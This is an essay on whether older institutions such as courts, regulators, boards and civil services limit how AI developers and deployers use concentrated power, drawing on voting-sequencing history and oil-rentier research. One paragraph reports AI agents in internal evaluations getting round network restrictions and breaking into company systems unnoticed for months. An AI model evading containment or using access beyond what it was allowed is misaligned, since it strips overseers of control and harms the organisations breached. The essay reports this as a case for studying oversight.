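# Do existing institutions limit how AI developers and deployers use concentrated power?

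## What it takes for an institution to limit the use of AI

A few companies and governments control the most capable AI systems. Most of the courts, regulators, auditors, legislatures, company boards and civil services that might restrain them are much older than the systems, and so is most of the law they apply. How far these institutions limit what those companies and governments do with AI depends on what the rules forbid and what happens when somebody breaks them.

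A law can forbid a use of AI without preventing it, as a hypothetical case shows. A city housing department rents a powerful AI model and wants it to identify tenants who are secretly subletting, then end their tenancies automatically. A statute from the 1980s forbids ending any tenancy before an official has heard the tenant. Before the statute can be enforced, someone must notice the violation, but the eviction letters look the same as they always did. A tenant who suspects a violation needs a court or complaints body with authority over the department, not only over the firm that supplied the model. The judge's job must not depend on the mayor, and the court must be able to order the department to stop before another family moves into the flat. If any of these conditions fails, the tenant stays evicted even though the statute is still in force.

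### The terms

The housing department is a *deployer*, meaning an organisation, public or private, that uses an AI system on its own authority. The firm that built and trained the model is a *developer*. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes nearly the same distinction. Article 3 defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal. The Act's closest term for a developer is "provider", which also covers a company that has someone else build a system and sells it under its own name.

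One organisation can be both developer and deployer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act's definition of a deployer doesn't limit the type of use, so a developer whose staff use its own model could also count as a deployer. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of recorded AI harms, found that the developer and deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of incidents.

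*Concentrated use* means use of AI, directed by a few people, that affects many who have no say in it. The eviction system is an example, because a handful of managers chose it and thousands of tenants are subject to it. Such use is not necessarily wrong, and a hospital that ranks patients for surgery this way may be doing it well. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that concentrated power is most problematic when the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain review. City tenants can rarely do the first three, so they depend almost entirely on review. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) goes further and describes what algorithmic systems do in welfare, immigration, criminal justice and housing as "acts of rule", which need the same legal authorisation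 as any other public power. Many of the strongest models are also *general-purpose*, able to perform many different tasks and run inside many products, so a single developer's choices can affect all of those fields.

A *pre-existing institution* is a body, law or procedure that was in force before the AI use in question, so a data protection law from 2018 is pre-existing for a chatbot from 2022. Older bodies do much of the governing even where governments have set out to govern AI. Four in five of the institutions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) existed before they were given an AI mandate.

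### Three kinds of limit

An *oversight body* is an organisation that examines another's conduct, such as an ombudsman (who investigates complaints against public bodies), an auditor, an inspector general or a data protection authority. It can search for problems that the people affected cannot see. An auditor, for example, can pull a thousand eviction files and find that none of them records a hearing, a pattern no single tenant could have seen. But oversight bodies usually lack the power to compel change. Ombudsmen and audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements, but Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, notes that they must usually leave enforcement to parliament. Oversight bodies may also lack expertise. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that the US Government Accountability Office and the inspectors general check federal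 agencies' AI from outside, because internal audit is not sufficient, but concedes that they would first need investment in technical capacity.

*Legal accountability* is the duty to answer in court or before a regulator, with a remedy or penalty if the organisation broke the law. It can compel an organisation that would rather not comply. A court can void the eviction, fine the department or award damages. But courts generally wait for someone to bring a case. Mei and Broyde complain that people can invoke their rights only after the harm has happened, and that the institutions claiming to speak for them often lack the standing to intervene. Legal accountability also faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider can't tell who was responsible for it. Courts often get round this by holding the whole organisation responsible,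 but that may leave every individual official unpunished.

An *internal check* is a limit inside the organisation, such as a board, a trust, an in-house lawyer or an employee who may refuse. People inside know first and can act before anything has happened. For example, the department's lawyer can read the contract before anyone signs it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) holds up an unusually strong check as a model. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Most internal checks are weaker, because the organisation pays the checker and can replace them. An employee whose superiors overrule them can still become a whistleblower, a term that the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses to cover disclosure to internal or external authorities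 or to the public. Their knowledge then reaches somebody who may have the power to act on it.

These limits work best in combination. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell studied countries, many of them in Latin America, that held fair elections but still failed to restrain their officials. In *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (1998), he argued that oversight agencies are rarely effective in isolation, and that in major cases they depend on courts or on a legislature willing to impeach. Crisp, Moreno and Shugart, in a chapter summarised at adambrown.info, think this approach treats the wrong problem. They argue that only voters can hold politicians to account, and that separate watchdogs would be unnecessary if voters could and would punish misdeeds. That objection has some force for elected governments, though some affected groups, such as tenants in public housing, may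 be too small to swing an election. It applies poorly to companies, because the people affected by an AI developer's choices do not elect its directors, and the shareholders who do may profit from the use at issue.

### Five questions

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information isn't enough on that definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about AI companies, say that the people meant to exercise control need information, authority, independence and time. Together these conditions give five questions to ask of any case:

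1. Could the institution learn of the use?
2. Had it authority over the actor?
3. Was it independent of the actor?
4. Could it stop the use or punish it?
5. Did it act in time?

Institutions have the most difficulty learning how AI is used when a company uses it only internally. Public products generate user reports, press coverage and outside research. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) find that systems used only inside their developer generate none of these. They describe a circular problem in which regulators need information for oversight that only oversight could compel companies to provide. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let officials request a company's code, data and model weights, but they would already have to know which company to investigate. Reporting requirements help only partly.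 California's law on frontier AI requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), it doesn't specify what they must disclose about the deployments themselves.

An institution may have the information it needs but lack the authority to act on it. The same congressional bill would apply enforcement only to systems that a company releases, so enforcement would not apply to a purely internal system, however dangerous. Geography can also limit an institution's authority. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz on the mismatch between corporations that move easily across borders and enforcers that are small, short of resources and confined to one sector and territory.

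Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen took millions from Enron and signed off on its accounts. The aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. Institutions can also lose their formal independence over time. O'Donnell observed that presidents who see their mandate as a licence to govern alone tend to ignore watchdogs at first, and later to abolish, co-opt or neutralise them.

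The power to stop or punish is effective only if somebody is willing to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years. It never used the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore treat a stop that nobody has ever used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". O'Donnell had similarly argued that oversight agencies must be both legally empowered and "factually willing and able" to act.

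Even people with full access can take too long to recognise a problem. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside regulator would presumably have taken longer.

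The chances of passing each test multiply, so an institution with an independent 80% chance on each of the five would pass them all only about a third of the time. In practice the chances are not independent. For example, a regulator with a credible power to punish will probably get its letters answered sooner. A single institution also need not pass every test alone. A journalist or an auditor can find out how AI is being used and a court can stop it, provided that the findings actually reach the court.

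### Before, during and after

An institution can limit a use of AI at three points. It *prevents* the use if the housing department's lawyer blocks the contract. It *interrupts* the use if a court suspends the evictions after the first two hundred. If the court awards damages three years later, it only *compensates*. Rosenbacke and colleagues use "control" only for action taken while it can still change the outcome. They argue that controlling an irreversible decision means acting before the point of no return.

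Compensation after the fact may also help prevent future harm, since Bovens notes that officials who expect a bad verdict adjust their policies beforehand. But a company has little reason to hold back if it expects to earn more from a use of AI than it will ever pay in fines, and damages can't give a tenant back the years spent living somewhere else.

Prevention is also the hardest of these to observe, because when the lawyer blocks the contract there is no eviction, lawsuit or newspaper story.

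### When the law protects the controller

Strong institutions do not always favour the people affected by AI. Property law lets the owner of a model decide who may inspect it. Speech law can give a company grounds to contest a duty to publish as compelled speech. Secrecy law matters at least as much. Many AI companies sell to governments, and Veitch, again drawing on Nemitz, describes how trade secrets and investigative privileges then shield both seller and buyer from public review. On this account, much of what companies do to escape accountability is lawful.

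*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) argues that states constrain AI companies but also strengthen them through subsidies, favourable rules and protection from antitrust action. So a court that works perfectly may still leave a concentrated use of AI in place. A court that upholds a company's rights against a government also limits the government, which may be the more dangerous user of the two.

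### Whether it matters which came first

*Sequencing* is the order in which a society acquires its institutions and the new powers or participants they must handle. Scholars have mostly debated it in connection with voting, asking whether courts and civil services did better when they were established before most people could vote. In established democracies the main institutions came before AI, so one might expect them to hold up. An old court has secure judges, a body of precedent and other agencies in the habit of obeying it, and it had these before any AI company was rich enough to influence its design. This expectation finds some support in O'Donnell's account, in which an institution's autonomy depends on other actors who respect its boundaries and will defend them.

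The opposite view is that these institutions relied on conditions that AI removes. States have always had some interest in their own power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that their dependence on human populations held it in check. A government that needs people to pay taxes and carry out orders has to keep enough of them willing, including officials who could refuse. If AI does the work, courts and statutes might remain but have less power to constrain the government. Veitch goes further and argues that autonomous AI is moving outside the categories of legal and illegal altogether, because the systems are not legal persons and sanctions do not change their behaviour. That argument is weaker when a few people direct a system, because they and their organisation are still legal persons whom a court can order and fine. Veitch gives the example of companies that copy material from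 the internet to train models, and accepts that the ordinary legal standard applies to them.

No controlled experiment can decide between these expectations, so we have to compare cases. Two bodies of history, one about voting and one about oil, provide evidence about the order of events. There are also half a dozen recent episodes in which older institutions dealt with AI or automated decisions. Asking the same five questions about each case can show where a limit failed and whether the failure had anything to do with AI. For example, courts were slow before AI, but a regulator has a new problem if it can no longer count on a clerk to object.

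*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of countries' capacity to steer their own use of AI, applies a common set of conditions in this way. It also distinguishes between formal arrangements, documented operation, and outcomes that someone can trace from the evidence to a decision and its implementation. This distinction is useful because many claims that an institution "works" rest on formal arrangements alone. For the housing department, the three would be a statute that requires hearings, records of hearings that took place, and a tenant who kept the flat because of a hearing.

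A handful of chosen cases can't show how often institutions succeed. Well-known cases leave out the uses of AI that nobody discovered, which makes institutions look more effective than they are. They also leave out most of the uses that a lawyer or a board quietly prevented, which makes institutions look less effective, and there is no good way to estimate the size of either gap. Countries also differ in wealth, politics and much else besides the age of their courts, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of age. Singh and Reuel acknowledge similar limits in their case studies, which mainly cover great powers and often can't establish whether a company weakened a state deliberately. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, from the jury to the product recall, and call them "principles, not proof", because people built them for slower risks that mostly stayed within one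 country. A single case can still refute a claim that something never happens. For example, one old statute that stopped one AI system in time would show that age alone doesn't make a law useless.

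## Courts and civil services built before mass voting

During the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, governments in Europe and the Americas extended the vote to millions of people. Some countries already had secure judges and a professional civil service. In others, mass voting came first, and politicians then built ministries to suit the new electorate. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s over whether this order explains why some governments are still less corrupt and better restrained than others. Their debate offers extensive evidence on how old institutions handle a new source of power.

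### Order, competition and inclusion

In his classic *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), Samuel Huntington argued that literacy, factory work and city life draw new groups with new demands into politics. If parties, courts and ministries can absorb those demands, the newcomers strengthen the government. If participation grows faster than institutions do, each group uses whatever means it has, so students riot, workers strike and eventually officers stage a coup. Huntington took age as one sign of a strong institution, since an organisation that has outlived its founders has probably had to adapt already. But he also thought that institutions decay. Fukuyama takes up this idea in *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), describing how rules made for one set of circumstances can grow rigid when the circumstances change, partly because people become attached to them. A court's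 age alone therefore doesn't show whether it is well tested or out of date.

Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971) distinguishes competition, meaning that opponents of the government can organise and try to replace it, from inclusion, meaning how many people may take part. Britain had competition long before it had much inclusion. Ministries rose and fell in Parliament for more than a century while only a small minority of men could vote. Dahl thought this was the safest route to democracy, because members of a small elite with similar interests can fairly easily trust that the losers of an election won't end up in prison. By the time workers got the vote, politicians were used to giving up office, and the workers' parties learned to do the same. Where everybody gets the vote at once, each side has to learn to tolerate opponents it already fears. Dahl also thought the gradual route was mostly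 no longer available, because few modern populations will wait generations for the vote.

Huntington was mainly concerned with order, which a dictatorship can also provide, while Dahl cared about whether rulers can lose power. Fukuyama separates these concerns by dividing political order into the state, which concentrates power, and the rule of law and accountability, which constrain it. On his account, China has a strong state and a weak rule of law, so building a capable state early doesn't guarantee that anything will restrain it.

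### Why a party leaves the civil service alone

Neither Huntington nor Dahl explains in much detail how an early institution survives the arrival of mass parties. Martin Shefter's *Party and Patronage* (1977) gives a mechanism for civil services, based on a comparison of Germany, England and Italy. Patronage means handing out government jobs and favours in return for political support. Shefter looked at what party leaders had to offer, whereas many scholars had blamed patronage on voters who were poor, or recently arrived from the countryside, and preferred a job to a policy.

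Suppose a party needs the votes of 200,000 newly enfranchised farm workers. It can promise them land reform, which would take years and also benefit its opponents' supporters. Or it can promise some of them jobs as postmen and customs clerks, which go only to loyal supporters and start soon after the election. Most party leaders would like to have such jobs to offer, but whether they do depends first on whether the party has access to government when it starts recruiting. A party founded by ministers and members of parliament has that access, while one founded by outsiders has to attract people with ideas, union branches and social clubs, as the socialist parties of imperial Germany did.

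A party that wins office will find it hard to give civil service jobs to its supporters if the service already recruits by examination and protects its staff from dismissal, and if a powerful group wants to keep those rules. Shefter called such a group a constituency for bureaucratic autonomy. In Germany it included officials from landed and university-educated families whose careers depended on the rules. When the monarchy fell in 1918 and party politicians took over the government, the civil service could still defend itself against them, and the new constitution guaranteed its members' tenure.

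If no such group exists, the party fills the posts with its supporters. Those supporters expect to keep their jobs, other voters expect the same treatment, and rival parties have to match the offer. After a few elections, the legislators who would need to vote for reform owe their own seats to patronage, which is why the order matters. A weak civil service has time to improve before mass parties form, but if they form first, thousands of people gain a reason to keep it weak.

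Fukuyama applies similar reasoning to five countries and concludes that the order in which a country builds a modern state and extends the vote "matters enormously." Prussia was militarily exposed and built an efficient administration to survive. In an article for The American Interest (2014), he dates the core of Germany's modern state to the early nineteenth century, well before mass democracy. Greece introduced universal male suffrage in 1864 without an autonomous administration, and Italy also extended the vote before it had a strong modern state. The United States gave the vote to all white men in the 1820s and was the first country to develop patronage on a mass scale. Britain's bureaucracy was also full of patronage, but the country introduced open examinations for much of its civil service in 1870, when most men still couldn't vote.

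Fukuyama doesn't think the outcome depends only on whether the civil service or mass voting came first. A coalition of business owners hurt by bad administration, western farmers angry at corrupt railway interests and urban middle-class reformers overcame the American patronage system. But it took decades, and Congress passed the main civil service law only in 1883, two years after a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield. A review published by Oxfam quotes Fukuyama's warning that most developing countries can't realistically build the state first, since none of them can imitate Prussia's century and a half of military struggle.

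Five countries is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides sequence. The Claremont Review of Books calls the argument elegant but says that it relies on stereotypes, that Italy's state is stronger than it looks, and that the euro is the main source of Greece's present corruption. The euro can't explain why Greece had seven times as many civil servants per head as Britain in the 1870s, a figure the same review takes from Fukuyama. But it is unclear how much an election law from 1864 contributes to Greece's corruption today.

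Prussia's civil service is also an awkward model for restraining rulers, because it was independent of the political parties but never of the king. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that let it dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents, and most of the remaining officials went on working. Job protection and examinations had kept politicians from selling off the post office, but offered little defence once one party controlled the whole state.

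### England after 1688

England is a better test of whether an institution can bind a ruler. Its Stuart kings had trouble borrowing because no court could make them repay. In 1672, Charles II suspended payments to the bankers who had lent to the Crown. Even a king who meant to repay couldn't prove it to lenders, so they lent little and charged high interest.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89 solved this problem. Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary on terms that barred the Crown from taxing without Parliament's consent. A costly war with France then forced the Crown to keep asking Parliament for money. A law of 1701 ended the Crown's power to dismiss judges at will. People who lent to the government and other property owners were well represented in Parliament, and could punish a default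 by refusing the next tax. Because the king could no longer easily break his promises, they became more credible. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest rates fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s.

The account explains why a ruler might accept a limit. The king gave up some discretion and gained an enormous capacity to fight wars. Parliament also did rather well on the five questions. From 1691 it had a commission to examine the public accounts. It had authority over taxes and could refuse them, and it acted in time because the Crown kept running out of money. It was weakest on independence, because ministers gave paid offices to many members of the House of Commons.

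The economic historians Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh raised a serious objection in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006). They studied British government borrowing from 1690 to 1790 and found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution. The rates responded to wars and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also didn't borrow more cheaply than European states that gave property weaker protection. If parliamentary control had made the Crown's promises credible straight away, rates should have fallen sooner. A defender can reply that lenders did lend more at once, in the middle of a long war, even if they charged high rates. Even so, the evidence suggests that lenders come to trust a new constitution slowly, over decades in which the government could default but doesn't.

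England also complicates the idea that strong states came first in Europe. Moller argues in *Democracy First or State First?* that both sides of the sequencing debate wrongly assume European rulers built states for centuries before anybody could hold them to account. Strong representative institutions already existed when the military competition of the sixteenth century set off large-scale state-building. Kings who wanted bigger armies had to bargain with assemblies that could refuse them, but could also use those assemblies to collect the money. If this is right, European history fits Dahl's account better than the Prussian example does, because limits on rulers developed as state power grew.

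### Whether autocrats build institutions

By 2007 the dispute had practical consequences, because the United States was trying to establish elected governments in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some analysts concluded that weak states should put off elections until they had a working administration and the rule of law. Carothers (2007), in *How Democracies Emerge*, called this a fallacy. He argued mainly that the advice relies on autocrats to build these institutions, and autocrats have good reasons not to, because an impartial court can rule against them and an effective civil service with its own legitimacy is a rival centre of authority. Wanting economic growth doesn't give them much reason to build these institutions either, since economies can grow without much progress towards the rule of law.

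Carothers accepted that a democratising country needs a state with a monopoly of force and some minimal capacity. But he denied that it needs capable and impartial institutions before it starts, and argued that alternation in power helps to produce them. Where conditions are difficult, he recommended that governments democratise gradually, without postponing democracy indefinitely. They can legalise independent media and associations and hold local elections, then widen political competition.

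Mansfield and Snyder (2007), in *Exchange*, replied that the order matters because countries taking their first steps from dictatorship towards elections are especially prone to civil and international war, while countries with a functioning bureaucracy and the elements of a legal system have often democratised peacefully. Their earlier statistical study, *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War* (2002), described how this happens. Politicians in a half-open system compete for mass support, nationalism is an easy way to win it, and weak institutions can't contain the competition. Mansfield and Snyder also warned that early elections can mobilise illiberal movements that then block democracy for a long time.

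The evidence on international war is fragile. Narang (2009), in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?*, reports very few cases in which an incomplete democracy with weak institutions took part in a war. The statistical relationship depends entirely on the dismemberment of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. This considerably weakens the most alarming part of the reply, but it doesn't affect the claims about civil war and illiberal movements.

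In *The Debate on “Sequencing”* (2007), Carothers complained that Mansfield and Snyder had not addressed his central claim, that authoritarian rule is at odds with building a democratic state. He seems to be right that this is the main issue, because "institutions first" is useful advice only if somebody in power wants to build them. The historical cases suggest that Prussian kings wanted to because they feared invasion, and English kings because they needed loans. Sheri Berman, another participant in the exchange, rejected any required sequence, arguing that today's successful democracies each took their own, often tumultuous, path.

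### What the statistics show

Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues (2021), in *One Road to Riches?*, ran the largest test of the state-first argument, using data on economic growth in about 180 countries from 1789 to 2019. They first compared Denmark, which built its state before democratising, with Greece, which did not. For this they used synthetic controls, in which researchers combine data from several other countries to approximate the one they are studying, then check whether the real country diverges from that composite. They then ran regressions across the whole sample, matched countries that resembled each other before they democratised, and grouped national histories into typical sequences to test whether the sequence predicted growth. They found little evidence for the state-first argument, and no general reduction in growth from democratising early.

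Part of the explanation may be that elections and bureaucracies can substitute for each other. *Democracy, State Capacity, and Economic Growth* (Knutsen, 2013) estimates that democracy raises growth in countries with weak states and has no such effect in countries with strong ones. Voters may stop a ruler from wrecking the economy where no competent official will. Wang and Xu (2018), in *Awakening Leviathan*, also challenge the sequence of building the state before democracy, arguing that democracy can itself strengthen the state.

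Growth is a poor measure of restraint, however. Gjerløw, Knutsen and Wig (2022), in *Democracy Works, Even in Weak States*, say that their research doesn't show whether building the state first prevents civil war or makes democracy more stable. Andersen and Doucette (2020), in *State First?*, did study stability, testing eight versions of the argument on data from 1789 to 2015. Democracies lasted longer and deepened more if they had a high-quality bureaucracy at their first democratic transition. State capacity, in the sense of control over territory, had no robust effect. This is the best statistical support for something like Shefter's view, and it suggests that an early civil service helps because it is impartial, whether or not it is powerful.

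The most direct evidence on courts comes from *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021). The study examined democratic decline between 1900 and 2019 in two stages, first whether a democracy avoided a substantial decline and then, if one began, whether it escaped collapse. Substantial declines were rare, with only 96 beginning in the 4,374 country-years in which a democracy was at risk. But democracy survived only 19 of the 84 declines that had ended by 2019.

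They then compared these outcomes with an index of judicial constraints, which combines the independence of judges with the executive's respect for court rulings and the constitution. They used probit models, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and adjusted for income, growth, coups, neighbouring countries and past experience of democracy. A higher judicial score was associated with better odds of avoiding a decline (coefficient 1.52, standard error 0.54) and of surviving one (1.89, standard error 0.70). The coefficients for legislative constraints were 0.08 and −0.05, both indistinguishable from zero.

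For a declining democracy with an 80% chance of surviving the coming year, the second probit coefficient implies that the chance would be about 89% if its judicial score were 0.2 higher on a 0-to-1 index. If those annual rates stayed constant, its chance of surviving five years would rise from 33% to 55%. The difference at the first stage is much smaller in practice, because almost all democracies avoid a decline in any given year anyway.

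These figures are encouraging for courts, but Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claims. One reason for caution is that a leader who plans to dismantle a democracy will often start by ignoring judges, which lowers the judicial score before the collapse. The researchers used each country's score from the year before, but this avoids the problem only if the attack on the courts takes less than a year. The index also measures only how strong courts are, not when the country built them. The closest measure of history is "democratic stock", a country's accumulated experience of democracy, which also predicted survival at both stages. A long democratic record therefore seems to help, but it reflects courts and elections operating together, so it can't show which should come first.

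### Shocks that widen small differences

Much of the sequencing debate concerns slow change, but a sudden shock can also test an institution. Social scientists use the term *critical juncture* for a shock after which small differences between societies become large ones. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) takes its example from a book by Acemoglu and Robinson. The Black Death killed between 30% and 50% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, which made workers scarce and pushed up wages. Lords in Eastern Europe had enough power to hold wages down, and serfdom there grew stronger. In Western Europe, workers kept more of their gains, and feudalism weakened.

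In 1351 the English Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers, which tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level. It largely failed in the long run because landowners competing for scarce workers kept breaking it. Nagar and Eaves's claim that Western lords didn't use their power to cap wages is therefore too simple. Western lords differed from Eastern lords more in what they could enforce than in what they wanted.

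Nagar and Eaves expect AI to be another such shock, and to widen the differences between institutions in different countries, for four reasons. AI affects many sectors, each in its own way. It moves faster than law, so governments first respond to any new problem with the laws they already have. Access is very unequal, with the United States and China holding over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance while 2.2 billion people are still offline. Governments also disagree about what AI is, so the United Arab Emirates appointed an AI minister while Britain set up an institute to test models for dangers. Nagar and Eaves expect less divergence if AI improves slowly and spreads quickly, since governments would then have time to copy each other.

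Their best evidence is about deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos of real people. They cite a 2024 study in which American social media platforms removed deepfakes that users reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. A US law made platforms act on copyright complaints, but no comparable law covered privacy. China adopted rules against deepfakes in 2022, though officials often applied them poorly. The American case supports the claim that old law shapes the response to new technology. It also shows that old law may protect the wrong thing, since the person in the picture needed privacy but the effective remedy belonged to the photograph's owner. The difference between the two countries does not by itself show whether older institutions restrain anyone.

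Acemoglu himself treats technology as partly a choice, whereas Nagar and Eaves mostly describe AI as a shock that institutions have to handle. In Acemoglu's framework, political institutions give some people formal power, and wealth and organisation give people informal power. These two kinds of power together determine a society's economic rules, which affect who will be rich and powerful in the next period. Institutions also influence which technologies people develop and adopt, and so who gains from them. He compares present decisions about AI to colonisation and the spread of industrial technology, because in each period small initial differences could have large effects. An institution can therefore fail well before any harmful use reaches a court, if it leaves the choice of what to build to people who gain from a harmful version.

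The framework also explains how strong institutions can entrench a bad arrangement. Acemoglu gives the example of colonial Barbados, where English planters had secure property rights over their land and enslaved workers, while most of the population had no right even to their own labour.

### People whom rulers needed

Almost all of these mechanisms involve newcomers who want something. Huntington's new groups press demands on the government. Shefter's voters want jobs, which gives party leaders a reason to give civil service posts to supporters. Dahl's newcomers want a share of power and accept the existing rules because they expect to win under them eventually. An institution that existed before these newcomers arrived shapes how they pursue aims they already have.

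The mechanisms that restrain rulers also depend on rulers needing other people. English kings needed lenders and taxpayers, and medieval landowners needed workers to bring in the harvest. Acemoglu's work on colonies gives perhaps the clearest example. European colonisers tried to set up coercive, extractive systems even in what became the United States and Australia, where large numbers of Europeans settled. Those attempts failed because poorer settlers could move to open land and the authorities were reluctant to treat them as harshly as they treated the native population. Elsewhere, colonisers from the same countries set up systems of forced extraction that lasted for generations.

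Rulers can also come to need other people less. Oil revenue can replace much of the money that taxpayers and lenders provide, and AI may replace much of the work that officials do.

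## Oil discovered before and after strong institutions

The English Parliament could restrain the Crown because the Crown kept running out of money and had to ask Parliament for more. A government with a large oil field has less need to ask anyone for money. Political scientists use the term *rentier state* for a state that lives mainly on income from a resource and depends little on taxing its people. Most of that income is rent, the difference between the price of a barrel and the cost of producing it.

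Suppose a government spends 100 a year and raises all of it in taxes, and half the taxpayers refuse to pay until it holds an election. The government loses 50 and probably has to negotiate. If oil provides 80 of the 100, the same protest costs it only 10, and it can use some of the oil money to buy off the protest's leaders. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) describe the same two advantages for a ruler, who can use oil rents to lower taxes and to pay for patronage.

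The *resource curse* is the broader idea that countries rich in resources tend to do worse than others. *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, a guest article on Econbrowser, compares 113 countries and estimates that growth between 1970 and 2024 was about 0.9% a year lower where fuels and minerals made up half of exports than in countries without resources. The political evidence is mostly about oil. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) reviews the research and concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption.

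Some rentier governments still spend generously on their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource rents of a little over $8,000 a year per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. This comparison comes from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine (2025) quote in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about AI. Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they feared a revolt. People may still be able to rebel even when withholding their taxes wouldn't put pressure on the government.

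### Norway and Nigeria

Shell-BP found commercial quantities of oil in Nigeria in 1956, when it was still a British colony. Nigeria became independent in 1960, so its parliament and federal civil service had only a few years of practice before army officers overthrew the government in January 1966. A civil war followed, and soldiers ruled for most of the years until 1999. Oil's share of federal revenue rose from about a quarter in 1970 to about four-fifths in 1974. In 2019 the national statistics office counted 40% of Nigerians as poor.

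Phillips Petroleum found Norway's first big oil field in 1969. According to the economist Steinar Holden, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, an active press and a civil service with little corruption. In 1972 parliament set up a state oil company and a separate regulator. A 1990 law created a fund for the state's oil income, and withdrawals require a vote of parliament. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, oil provides about 30% of state revenue, and by 2025 the fund held over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

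The timing of events in Nigeria complicates the apparent lesson about whether oil or strong institutions came first. The first coup came before oil dominated the budget, so oil revenue can hardly have been the main reason that elected government collapsed. When large oil revenues arrived in the 1970s, they went to a military government that already didn't answer to voters, and they made holding power much more valuable.

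### Producers and grabbers

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, built a model of how the same windfall can help one country and harm another. In the model, an economy has a fixed number of entrepreneurs, N, who can each be a producer, who runs a firm, or a "grabber", who works full time on getting a share of the resource rent, R. For example, a producer might own a cement factory while an equally talented grabber lobbies the oil ministry.

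The model represents institutions as a number, λ, the rent each producer receives divided by the rent each grabber receives. If λ is 0, grabbers take all the rent. If λ is 1, a grabber gets the same rent as a producer but gives up the profits of a firm.

Suppose 100 entrepreneurs would each earn 3 from a firm if they all produced, and the total rent is 100. Each producer then gets 3 + 1 = 4, including an equal share of the rent. With λ at 0.4, the first person to switch to grabbing would get 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, so nobody switches. If a rise in oil prices triples the rent, producers get 3 + 3 = 6, but the first grabber would get 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5. People start leaving their firms, although no law or official has changed.

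The general threshold is

λ* = R ÷ (R + Nπ),

where π is the profit of each firm when everybody produces. In the example it rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Institutions that were good enough for a small windfall can therefore be too weak for a large one.

Below the threshold, extra oil in the model makes the whole country poorer because firms depend on each other's demand. Each entrepreneur who stops producing shrinks the market for what the others make, which lowers their profits and pushes more of them into grabbing. The resulting loss is larger than the windfall from the oil.

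Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 87 countries, using growth in income per person between 1965 and 1990. Their measure of resources was exports of raw materials as a share of national income in 1970. Their institutional index runs from 0 to 1 and averages ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risk that a government will seize property or repudiate contracts. Earlier work on the same data by Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner had assumed that resources have the same effect everywhere. Mehlum and colleagues added an interaction term, resources multiplied by institutional quality, which allows the effect to differ between countries. They estimated the effect of resources on annual growth as

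−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality.

Nigeria scored 0.31, which gives −14.34 + 4.77 = −9.57. If its raw material exports grew by 10% of national income, the predicted loss would be about 0.96 percentage points of growth a year, leaving income per person 21% lower after 25 years. Norway scored 0.96, which gives −14.34 + 14.78 = +0.44. The same increase in exports would add 0.04 points of growth a year, raising income per person by about 1% over 25 years. The predicted effect turns from negative to positive at a score of 0.93.

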